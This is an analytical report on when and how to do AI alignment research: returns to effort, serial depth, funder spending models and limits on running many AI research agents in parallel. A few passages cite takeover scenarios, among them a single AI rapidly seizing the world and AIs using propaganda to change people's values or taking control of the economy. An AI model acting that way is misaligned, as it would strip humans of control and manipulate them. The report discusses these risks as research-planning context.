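Even when adding people to a problem wouldn't speed up the work, it can make a solution more likely, unless those already working on it are sure to succeed. Suppose the theorist on the four-year problem has only a 50% chance of being on the right track. The chance of a solution in time then falls from 70% to 35%. Adding a second theorist with a different idea and an independent 50% chance would raise it to 52.5%, although neither would finish any sooner.

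### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

These examples assume that somebody knows how much work the problem needs, but for many research problems nobody knows this even to within a factor of ten. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt suggests a simple model for such problems, in which researchers achieve nothing until their total work reaches some threshold, and then solve the problem completely. If we know little enough about a problem, its threshold is about as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 person-years as between 10,000 and 100,000.

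Let x be the lowest plausible threshold and y the highest. For total work z between them, the chance of success is

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

and one more unit of work adds about 1/(z × ln(y/x)).

If x is 1,000 person-years and y is a million, then 10,000 person-years give a one in three chance of success and 100,000 give two in three. Each doubling of the work adds 10 percentage points, but doubling takes 100 times as much extra work from 100,000 person-years as from 1,000. An extra person-year therefore raises the chance of success 100 times as much on a problem that has had 1,000 person-years of work as on one that has had 100,000, so neglected problems gain most. When there is a deadline, z is all the work people will have done by then, including work that hasn't started yet. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses this version to compare early and late arrival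 of AI.

*Most problems* argues that, if this rule holds, neglect usually matters more than difficulty. It assumes that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and the post argues that few solvable problems are that hard. A problem ten times easier would almost certainly be solved by the next doubling, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems therefore differ in difficulty by no more than a factor of 100, while the amount of work going into them can differ by a factor of a million. One commenter warned that a field may be empty because nobody has found anything useful to do there.

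People can also easily overestimate how neglected a problem is. *ITN 201* (2025) warns against defining a problem broadly when judging its importance but narrowly when counting the work on it. If 1,000 people work on alignment and ten of them study one part of it, someone who gives that part the importance of the whole problem but counts only those ten people will overestimate its neglect a hundredfold.

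Uncertainty about difficulty also weakens a common argument for joining a cause. Suppose the best guess is that a problem needs 12,000 person-years of work, the world is on course to do 10,000, and a campaign could add 3,000. If the guess were exactly right, the campaign would turn certain failure into certain success. But if the true requirement could be anywhere from 1,000 to a million person-years, the campaign adds less than four percentage points to the chance of success. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) recommends "moderate fatalism" about such problems: you probably won't make the difference, but a small chance of doing so may still justify the effort.

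A related mistake is to estimate one person's impact by dividing the whole field's achievement by the number of people in it. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* originally did this, starting from a 10% chance that alignment researchers would prevent a disaster. A commenter replied that 500 researchers would be much more than half as likely to succeed as 1,000. For example, if 1,000 researchers had a 10% chance and 500 had an 8% chance, the second 500 would add only two percentage points, a quarter as much as the first 500.

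### When a problem needs a critical amount of work

With a different curve, the advice can be the opposite. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assume that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀)))

Here R is the amount of research, R₀ is the amount that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The chance rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The full model also includes influence over AI developers.

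The next table compares the two rules. The logarithmic rule uses a range of 1,000 to a million person-years. In the S-shaped rule, R₀ is 20,000 person-years, and the chance rises from about 5% at 10,000 to about 95% at 30,000.

| Person-years by the deadline | Logarithmic: chance of success | Gain from 1,000 more | S-shaped: chance of success | Gain from 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 23% | 2.6 points | 1% | 0.4 points |
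| 10,000 | 33% | 1.4 points | 5% | 1.6 points |
| 20,000 | 43% | 0.7 points | 50% | 7.4 points |
| 40,000 | 53% | 0.4 points | over 99% | under 0.1 points |

On the logarithmic curve, extra work always helps most on the problem that has had the least. On the S-shaped curve, it helps most on a problem that has had 20,000 person-years. A problem with 5,000 is close to hopeless unless the effort is multiplied several times over, and one with 40,000 hardly needs more work. At 10,000 person-years, the next 1,000 add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of success on both curves, even though one puts that chance at 33% and the other at 5%, so the gain from extra work doesn't show whether the problem is going well.

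The S-shaped curve also reverses the commenter's point about averages. The first 10,000 person-years add an average of about half a point per 1,000, but the next 1,000 add three times as much.

Cook and Corlouer's results also show that each tenfold increase in budget added more to success than the last. Their measure of success, which discounts successes that come later, was 4% with 1% of the money they assumed safety funders had, 9% with a tenth of it, 32% with all of it and 67% with ten times as much. Under a logarithmic rule, every tenfold increase would add the same amount.

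The same S-curve can also mean different things depending on the scale used for effort. Suppose the chance of success is R/(R + 20,000), where R is in person-years. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, this is a symmetric S centered on 20,000. But the first 1,000 person-years add almost five percentage points, while the 1,000 after the first 20,000 add only 1.2, so early work is worth more than work in the middle. Work in the middle adds the most only if the curve is steep there on an ordinary scale, and drawing such a curve means assuming we know roughly how hard the problem is. The S in the table, for example, implies about a 90% chance that the problem needs between 10,000 and 30,000 person-years.

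### Which curve fits?

The logarithmic rule fits best when we have little idea how hard a problem is. By Cotton-Barratt's rough test, the rule is a reasonable starting point if we wouldn't put more than a 30% chance on the difficulty falling within any particular tenfold range.

Evidence of a minimum cost favours the S-shaped curve. A commenter on *Most problems* gave the example of COVID vaccines. One or two million dollars clearly couldn't pay for vaccinating billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion could make a real difference. The logarithmic rule would have made the first few million dollars extremely valuable, because nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine. We should also expect an S if a solution has many parts that are useless on their own, or if similar projects all needed about the same amount of work.

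For alignment, the comparisons in *How hard a problem is alignment* support something between the logarithmic rule and an S-curve. Roger's range, from steam-engine safety at 15,000 person-years to Apollo at 3.5 million, is wide enough for the logarithmic rule, but it starts above the 10,000 or so person-years that researchers may have done already. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 would then give only a 5% chance of success, because the first half of the extra work would only reach the bottom of the range. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 would add 13 percentage points. If we knew that alignment was as large as Apollo, we would be on the flat left end of an S-curve, where a few hundred more researchers would make almost no difference and only an enormous programme would help.

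The history of research gives some support to the logarithmic rule for whole fields. Cotton-Barratt noted in 2014 that the US had approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate although spending on research had grown exponentially. This fits logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. *Most problems* makes the same argument about mathematics, where a roughly constant share of open conjectures is resolved each year while the number of mathematicians grows.

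A simple model explains why fields might behave like this. Suppose a field has ten problems that need one person-year each, ten that need 10 and ten that need 100. If researchers start with the easiest, they solve the first ten problems after 10 person-years, 20 after 110 and all 30 after 1,110. Each group of ten takes ten times as much work as the one before. Cotton-Barratt shows that the pattern roughly holds even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy, although it is less accurate near the beginning and end of a field. One study he cites found logarithmic returns in mature fields, but in new ones progress grew with the square root of the number of people. Four times as many people would then make twice as much progress, so people who join later contribute more than the logarithmic rule implies. Alignment is probably still closer to a new field than a mature one.

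In these historical records, progress stayed steady as effort grew, but that would also happen if serial time were limiting the field and extra researchers added nothing. Drug trials take years, for example, and mathematicians may have to wait for one another's results. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need cases in which effort rose or fell suddenly, so that we could see whether the rate of progress changed too.

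A lack of success is also hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), an economic theory paper, models someone who can keep working on their current approaches or spend resources looking for new ones. When they fail, they can't tell whether the approach is wrong or the problem is hard. This uncertainty can give them good reason to return to an approach they had abandoned, which they would never do if they knew how hard the problem was. Researchers may have put 10,000 person-years into alignment without solving it because it needs vastly more work, or because much of that work went into approaches that could never have succeeded.

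## Should work start now or wait, and for which arrival date?

Putting off a project lowers its chance of finishing in time, but people who wait may learn that a different project would do more good. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, weighed these two effects in 2014, 12 years before he argued for broad timelines. (An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's prospects.)

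Waiting has an advantage because the further off a risk is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would reduce it. Ord calls this nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Her choice was reasonable given what she knew, but she would have achieved more by working later. Anyone doing such research in 2014 had to guess what advanced AI would look like, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not appear until 2017.

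Ord also gives reasons to start early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course sooner wastes less effort. People who improve their skills or their organisations early benefit for longer. Early work can also attract more workers. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement might well produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grew too fast might lose its values or collapse. His last reason is that some work has serial depth, meaning its stages must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper.

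He was least sure about serial depth. He agreed that nobody should save all the research for the final year, but the examples he knew from the business literature seemed to need a head start of a couple of years at most. Those examples may be a poor guide to the research Soares has in mind, because companies usually begin projects they roughly know how to finish. Einstein, by contrast, needed eight years for general relativity. Even a two-year head start is hard to arrange when nobody knows the deadline.

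Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. At the time, he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on growth, training and choosing a direction, and doing more research on specific risks in later decades.

Under the illustrative deadline probabilities from the previous section, a project started five years from now is less likely to finish in time than one started today. Waiting is worthwhile only if it lets people choose a project that is enough better to make up for that lower chance.

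| Serial span | In time if work starts now | In time if work starts in five years | How many times as useful the later project must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 4 years | 70% | 41% | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 38% | 23% | 1.7 |
| 25 years | 15.5% | 13% | 1.2 |

A tenfold gain would justify waiting in every row, but Ord was thinking of a wait of decades. If that gain built up steadily over 30 years, research would become about 8% more useful each year, or 1.5 times as useful after five years. That would justify waiting on the 25-year problem but not on the other three.

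People also learn little by waiting unless somebody investigates the risk in the meantime. Ord made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or which parts of it matter, and for research that gives the subject enough academic standing to attract other people.

### Is it enough to wait for a warning?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should usually wait to work on a problem until it appears in a substantial form. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he explains that resources saved until then will have grown. He allows exceptions, such as when people have unusual influence early on, but thinks each one needs an argument.

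For AI, he thought the best argument was a scenario called "foom", in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it takes over the world. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied in 2019 with *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, arguing that people could lose control even if many AI systems advanced together. Property rights might not protect people from much more capable AIs. Aligned systems might cost more to build and run, so they might never catch up with unaligned systems that came first. AIs might also gain control of most of the economy within a few years, or use propaganda and clever arguments to change people's beliefs and values.

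These are reasons to have a solution ready before AI becomes very capable, but they don't show that work on it must start long beforehand. Hanson argued in the comments that solving problems mostly depends on the total resources people devote to them, not on time. He allowed that some problems have "intrinsic clocks", but this didn't look like one to him. He thought a few people should work on it now, so that somebody could tell everyone else when AGI was getting close. He distrusted calls for more than that, because researchers in most fields say their own field deserves more money.

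Dai answered that even if AGI was a century away, the safest approaches seemed to require solving hard philosophical problems, which might take the whole century. He thought that waiting for a clear ten-year warning before starting would be close to hopeless. Hanson doubted that solving such problems would help much, and expected researchers to do plenty of useful work once they could see what the systems were like.

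In this report's terms, Hanson thinks alignment requires a lot of total work but has a short serial span, while Dai thinks the serial span could be very long. Hanson's policy is safe only if the span is shorter than the warning time, and neither offered much evidence about the span's length.

Waiting since then could have reduced the chance of solving a problem in time. Suppose a problem takes ten years and some researchers waited for a warning before starting, which came when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. They would finish around January 2033, with a 37% chance of being in time on Kokotajlo's distribution. Researchers who started in January 2019 would finish in January 2029, with a 72% chance. For a two-year problem, waiting would have made no difference to that chance, because both groups would have finished by now.

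Dai's argument is weaker for problems that take a century. Ord gives only a 10% chance that transformative AI is more than 100 years away, so research on those problems will probably finish too late even if it starts now. The argument is stronger for problems that take perhaps 10 to 20 years, which is longer than the warning researchers might plausibly get but short enough that they might finish in time. Dai thought the difficulty of the philosophical problems was also a reason to look for approaches that might be just as safe without solving them.

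He also questioned whether people can save resources for later. A funder can invest money, but a researcher who stays out of the field now doesn't create extra researchers later. Money already seemed easier to find than talented people, and he expected that gap to grow once the warning signs were clear. A funder who saved until then would be adding to funds that were already hard to spend well.

Another reader suggested preparing for whichever scenario would otherwise get less attention. Suppose a sudden takeover and a gradual one are equally likely, but the gradual one would provide enough evidence to attract ten times as much funding. People who are already concerned should then work on the sudden one, because other funders will pay for work on the gradual one once they see evidence of it.

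### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt had developed a fuller version of this argument in 2015, with early and late arrival in place of sudden and gradual takeover. He compared work that would help if roughly human-level AI came within 20 years, by 2035, with work that would help if it came in the 50 years after that. The first model multiplies three ratios:

value of early work / value of late work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

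Here S stands for soon and L for later. For each scenario, p is its probability, n is how relevant today's work would be to it (which allows for nearsightedness), and r is the total work that people will have done by the time AI arrives. The r term is inverted because, under the logarithmic rule, an extra unit of work is worth less the more work people do in total. If AI comes late, r will be larger because many more people will have had time to help.

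He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the values. Eight estimated the first ratio after a discussion, and he collected five estimates for each of the others. The last row is for the second model.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by arrival, late to early | 10 | 1.4–30 |
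| Work already done, late to early | 3 | 1–10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely. The main reason is that people will do ten times as much work if AI arrives late.

The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do. In the second model, Cotton-Barratt makes nearly the opposite assumption, that work on each problem grows exponentially from the work people have already done. Suppose a problem has had 1,000 person-years of work and somebody adds ten. The total is now 1% larger, and it stays 1% larger than it would have been for as long as the growth continues. On the logarithmic rule, a total that is 1% larger adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives. What matters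 is then how much work each problem has had so far, and the ratio becomes

p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

where h is the work already done. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late work is about one and a half times as valuable as early work.

Cotton-Barratt chose assumptions that err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Real fields attract people by doing good work, but they don't grow exponentially forever. The inputs are also very uncertain. The first model gives 0.12 if we combine all the lowest estimates and 153 if we combine all the highest. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that people might be doing too little to prepare for early arrival. He suspected that they also avoided it for fear of looking foolish, since someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will probably seem to have wasted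 that time.

The probabilities have changed a great deal since 2015. The next table keeps his other median estimates and replaces only the first ratio. A result above 1 favours early work.

| Whose probabilities | Early period | Late period | Ratio | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2015 | to 2035 | 2035–2085 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Ord, 2026 | next 5 years: 20% | 5–100 years: 70% | 0.29 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
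| Ord, 2026 | to 2038: 50% | 2038–2126: 40% | 1.25 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Kokotajlo | to January 2033: 63% | after that: 37% | 1.7 | 26 | 5.1 |

With the new probabilities, the first model favours early work more strongly in every row, and the second now favours it in two of the three new rows. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the forecasters define advanced AI differently and the periods differ in length.

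The old values for the other ratios may also be wrong by now. The tenfold difference in total work still seems reasonable, because at Roger's growth rate of 20% a year the total takes about 13 years to grow tenfold. But the second model assumes that three times as much work has gone into late arrival as into early arrival. Much recent research has been on current systems, so it may be more relevant to early arrival. If that ratio is reversed, the second model gives 0.4 for Ord's distribution divided at 2038, which favours late work again.

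Neither model accounts for the minimum time that some work takes no matter how many people do it. A theory that takes ten years to develop can't help if AI arrives within ten years, even if work starts now and however neglected that possibility is. The models are more useful for deciding which arrival date people should prepare for when their work could be ready for either.

### How fast should funders spend?

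Funders face a similar choice, because they can invest money and spend it later. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer modelled this choice for a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Spending builds up stocks of research and influence, which both lose value over time. In their main estimates, research loses 3% of its value a year, and influence loses half in under three years. The two stocks together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve.

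The table shows the best average share of the funder's money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The dates are median arrival dates for AGI. Two of the hard cases are shown as ranges because their figures vary somewhat within the essay.

| Difficulty of a good outcome | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Funders were then spending at most 3% a year. A funder who spent only what the money earned would have done almost as well as with the best plan, which was usually 5% to 15% better.

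If the median forecast for AGI's arrival is 2030, a funder should spend fastest when the problem is hard, because there is little time to save. If the median is 2040 or 2050, a funder facing a hard problem should spend more slowly, to save enough to reach the level of funding where extra money most improves the chance of success. Cook and Corlouer found few cases in which a funder who expected AGI soon should save in the hope that it came late. In those cases, the problem was hard, other catastrophes were unlikely, and influence either stayed cheap or didn't matter much.

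A warning shortly before AGI helped a lot. If funders learned the date six months ahead and could spend 10% of their money in that time, the measure of success was 36% higher, in relative terms, than with no warning. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it was 56% higher. Success would therefore rise from 32% under the assumed budget to about 43% and 49%, respectively. The possibility of a warning also made it best to spend faster beforehand.

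These gains depend on the assumption that money can buy research within months. Leaving out the losses over time, the equation for research is

dR/dt = x^η R^α

where R is the stock of research and x is the yearly spending on it. They set η at 0.3, so doubling the speed of research takes about ten times the yearly spending. Finishing in half the time therefore costs about five times as much in total. This makes hurrying expensive but never impossible, and a rich enough funder could buy a 25-year theory in a year.

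Cook and Corlouer used α to represent how serial research is. If α is −0.5, new spending achieves about 29% less each time the stock of research doubles, as it might in a field held up by a few problems that only a few people can solve. If α is 0.5, new spending achieves about 41% more with each doubling, because earlier work has divided the problem into parts. They used zero in their main results, and found that it was better to spend faster at both −0.5 and 0.5 than at zero. This surprised them less for parallelizable research (0.5) than for serial research (−0.5), and they left the serial result for later work.

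In the equation, α seems to measure how hard a problem is rather than how much serial time it needs. For any value of α, a funder who spends $100 million one year and $400 million the next gets the same research as one who spends those amounts in reverse order. A lower α makes each further advance cost more but doesn't require any step to wait for another. That fits the result for parallelizable research, since an easier problem called for faster spending when the median was 2040. It doesn't explain the serial result, because a harder problem called for slower spending with the same median. The model therefore can't show when someone should start a long chain of research.

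The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook said he had sometimes spent only five minutes on one. It leaves out safety research funded by others and assumes that spending can't change when AGI arrives. Its starting budget of $4 billion was based partly on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt within three weeks of publication. Halving that budget lowers the model's measure of success from 32% to 22%. Funders who save for a later push also risk losing the money before they can spend it.

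Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model, which favours much slower spending. A funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough. In this model, everyone dies if AGI arrives before enough research has been done.

| Median date for AGI | Best spending |
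|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| around 2050 | at most 3% a year |
| 100 years away | nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Spending is slower partly because Dickens values the money left over once AGI has arrived safely. In an earlier version, money was useful only for preventing extinction, and the funder spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. So a funder needs to decide what else the money is for before deciding how fast to spend it.

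A commenter asked what would change if the scarce resource was people instead of money. Dickens modeled recruitment as an investment that returns 20% a year, assuming a median AGI date of 2050 and a workforce 1% of the size the problem would probably need. In that model, the best plan was to only recruit until 2050 and then start research, even though there would be an even chance that AGI had already arrived. The plan also assumes that research happens as soon as somebody pays for it, which Dickens calls unrealistic. If the research involved ten years of work that had to be done in sequence, starting in 2050 would mean finishing in 2060.

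### Planning for a broad range of dates

By 2026 Ord was more in favour of starting long research projects now. In *Broad Timelines*, published that March, he recommended planning for the whole range of possible dates. He thought governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for AI that arrives soon, and put somewhat more effort into this than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least ready then. But he thought people already working on AI safety might have gone too far in that direction, and might be assuming early arrival when they should only be guarding against it.

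Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field, training students or doing foundational research. Some long-term projects also grow over time. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

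Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. How much more valuable a longer project must be than a shorter one depends on the forecast. On Kokotajlo's distribution, a two-year project has a 72% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year project has a 24% chance, so the ten-year project must be three times as valuable to be an equally good choice. On Ord's own distribution, the chances are roughly 93% and 59%, so it must be about 1.6 times as valuable.

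A long project must also suit the world in which it finishes. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the leading companies and the US president will probably be the same as today. By 2035, other companies may lead, AI may have a different basic design, and the public may feel much more strongly about it. Ord therefore advises people preparing for late arrival to rely less both on the details of today's systems and on friendly relations with whoever is in charge now. He also advises them to avoid claims that would discredit them if AI took longer than expected.

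One reader of *Broad Timelines* agreed that the range of dates is wide but thought most people should concentrate on early arrival. He put the chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years at about 25%, and within five years at 50%. He argued that early arrival is riskier, more neglected, and easier to plan for because less will have changed. He also expected work for early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI came late, and thought work for late arrival was less often useful if AI came early. Another reader did not think the field was preparing well for early arrival. He argued that if there is little time to solve alignment, more people should be trying to gain time than are doing so now.

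In January 2026, Forethought published a research note that questions whether early arrival offers more influence. The longer version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, compares full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. It points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. With early automation, a few people might seize power before institutions could respond. With very late automation, authoritarian governments might have more influence. By two rough estimates in the note, a future without takeover would be 29% or 54% more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027. On those figures, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

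The note concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on early automation, because they may be able to reduce the risk more in that case. Funders should aim for around 2035, since the later date gives them more time to find good uses for large sums. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover should perhaps aim for 2045. The estimates are rough guesses, and the note leaves out how likely each date is. The advice about 2027 is also going out of date, because by October 2026 almost no new project could be ready for the start of 2027.

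In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney thinks the reasons for concentrating on early arrival are a bit stronger, so as a compromise people should perhaps plan for the date by which they see a 30% chance of arrival. That date is early 2029 on Kokotajlo's distribution and probably around 2033 on Ord's. Delaney adds that people with the same forecast should still specialise, with staff at leading AI companies preparing for very early arrival and school pupils for later dates.

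Planning for arrival in early 2029 would rule out all research that takes more than about two years. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord accepted that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages but rejected advice that everyone choose projects that produce results quickly.

People often defend concentrating on early arrival by saying that there will still be time for other work if AI arrives late, which is mostly right for parallelizable research but can be wrong for research with a long serial span. Suppose AI will arrive in 2040, and people spend 2026 through 2030 preparing for early arrival. If ten people then start a set of tests that needs 40 person-years, they will finish in 2035. But a theory with a serial span of 12 years, also started in 2031, will be ready in 2043, three years too late. If one person had started it in 2026, it would have been ready in 2038.

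## Can later AI systems do the slow work quickly?

A theory that takes a person 12 years might take an AI system much less time. People who expect this often favour deferral, which means leaving a problem to later researchers or later AI systems. Whether AI can make up for the late start depends on how it helps. Developers can run more copies of a system at once, make each copy think faster, or build a system with better judgement about which ideas to try.

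Extra copies will probably be the most plentiful kind of help from later AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading company already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI systems matched expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems. In Soares's toy model, splitting the total work evenly among a million researchers would give each about nine hours of it. The work would still take at least 25 years, because extra copies don't shorten the serial span.

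Faster thinking and better judgement can both shorten the time a problem takes to solve. Suppose a theory takes one researcher eight years to develop, with six years spent thinking and two spent waiting for experiments to run. Half of the thinking and half of the waiting are spent on ideas that turn out to be wrong.

| Who does the work | Thinking | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 6 years | 2 years | 8 years |
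| A thousand copies, taking the same steps in order | 6 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| A system that thinks ten times as fast | 0.6 years | 2 years | 2.6 years |
| A system that avoids every wrong idea | 3 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| A system that does both | 0.3 years | 1 year | 1.3 years |

A thousand copies could also finish in four years if somebody could list all the ideas at the start, because the copies could then try them all at once. They can't do this if researchers only think of each idea after the previous one fails.

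Thinking ten times as fast makes this project only about three times as fast, and even unlimited thinking speed could not bring it below two years. Similarly, according to the economics paper *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, AI's effect on a whole field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research, treating the number of automated researchers separately from their ability. Greater efficiency lets a developer run more automated researchers, and greater capability lets them do more of the research tasks. In the model, if only efficiency improves, progress slows because people still have to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, which can't sustain exponential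 growth when ideas keep getting harder to find.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress rely on a feedback loop, such as the one described in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). AI systems find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Progress accelerates if research effort grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues report evidence that it would. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared.

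Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argued in July 2026 that such models leave out how well people can divide research. Since a repeated discovery is worth little, doubling the number of researchers helps only if they can do different useful things at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelization technology, and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example. In symbols, the research input that counts is

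E = min(I, Q)

where I is the input available and Q is the most that current parallelization technology can put to use. If a company has a million agents but can only divide the work among 10,000, another million agents add nothing.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to organise them. Automation could reverse this, because the number of AI researchers might grow much faster than the number of human ones ever did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, estimates that the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. With their λ of 0.75, a 25-fold increase would make research about 11 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow in a footnote that λ might fall as the number grows, because AI researchers could take the most easily divided tasks first. Trammell's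 limit is stricter, because an extra researcher beyond Q achieves nothing.

He describes three cases, which differ in how fast parallelization technology improves once AI does all the research:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs grow | It accelerates as much as the usual models predict |
| Faster than technology in general, but more slowly than research inputs | It still accelerates explosively, but later |
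| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may become faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

The limit applies to AI research too, because no company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once. Even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and their choices depend on earlier results.

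Experiments also involve steps that must be done in order, such as the updates within a training run. Trammell calls this serial depth. Only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten these steps. Chan and colleagues note that training runs for leading models can take three months or more. A line of research that needs four such runs, each designed using the results of the last, would therefore take at least a year. Developers could save time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by training more efficiently, but nobody knows how much time this could save.

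Coordinating researchers may get much easier. The newcomers Brooks described slowed a project because somebody had to train them, but a new copy of an AI system can start with everything the other copies know, and the copies can share code and experiment records directly. Trammell therefore expects that replacing people with AI may cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. After that, the number would rise only as fast as somebody found better ways to organise the work.

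Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make their systems more varied. He doesn't claim that these limits will prevent or even delay an explosion, only that hardly anyone has measured them.

He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. Beyond some size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Researchers could then see whether better coordination tools raise that size.

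### What happens when researchers add agents

Several research teams have run experiments similar to this one. *Agensh* (2026) tested how well groups of up to 1,024 agents could re-create pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. Each group had six hours, and its score was the share of tests its version passed.

| Agents | Tests passed | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
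| 1 | 33.9% | |
| 128 | 50.9% | 2.4 points |
| 1,024 | 55.1% | 1.4 points |

The last 896 agents together added only four percentage points. Alignment research would probably be harder to divide, because an existing program shows which parts the new one needs, while nobody has a finished theory of alignment to copy.

How much a group gains also depends on whether its members have learned to work together. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a small company, in which one agent hires up to eight others and they share messages and files. The companies got about the same average score as a single agent that generated as much text, in roughly a third of the estimated running time. Two other models without this training, run as the same kind of company, each did worse than a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. This fits Trammell's view that the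 means of cooperation can matter as much as the number of agents.

The experiment most similar to his NanoGPT one gave a discouraging result. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with four on four tasks. Four agents did no better than one on nanochat-autoresearch, in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model. On AHC014, four agents scored 21% higher than one, but improved by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget. Letting the agents communicate didn't stop progress from levelling off. Agents that both communicated and discarded their earlier sessions did better, and on one task they ended 15% ahead of agents working independently.

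Soares thinks that in science, newcomers who are less used to the old ideas find better ones. A new copy of an AI system is a little like such a newcomer, and it can start within seconds. But it has the same training as the earlier copy, so it may share mistaken concepts that a person from another generation would question.

Better organisation has helped in other experiments too. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) had agents speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. When agents shared their experience and had specialised roles, their programs ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from agents exploring independently. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, dividing 100 agents into medium-sized teams worked better than using one big team or 100 separate agents.

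*AIRA_2* fits a formula for how an agent system's score depends on the number of agents and the time they have. In this formula, the score approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, however little time they have. This rules out a serial span from the start, so the formula's close fit to the data is not evidence against one.

### Where AI researchers have succeeded and failed

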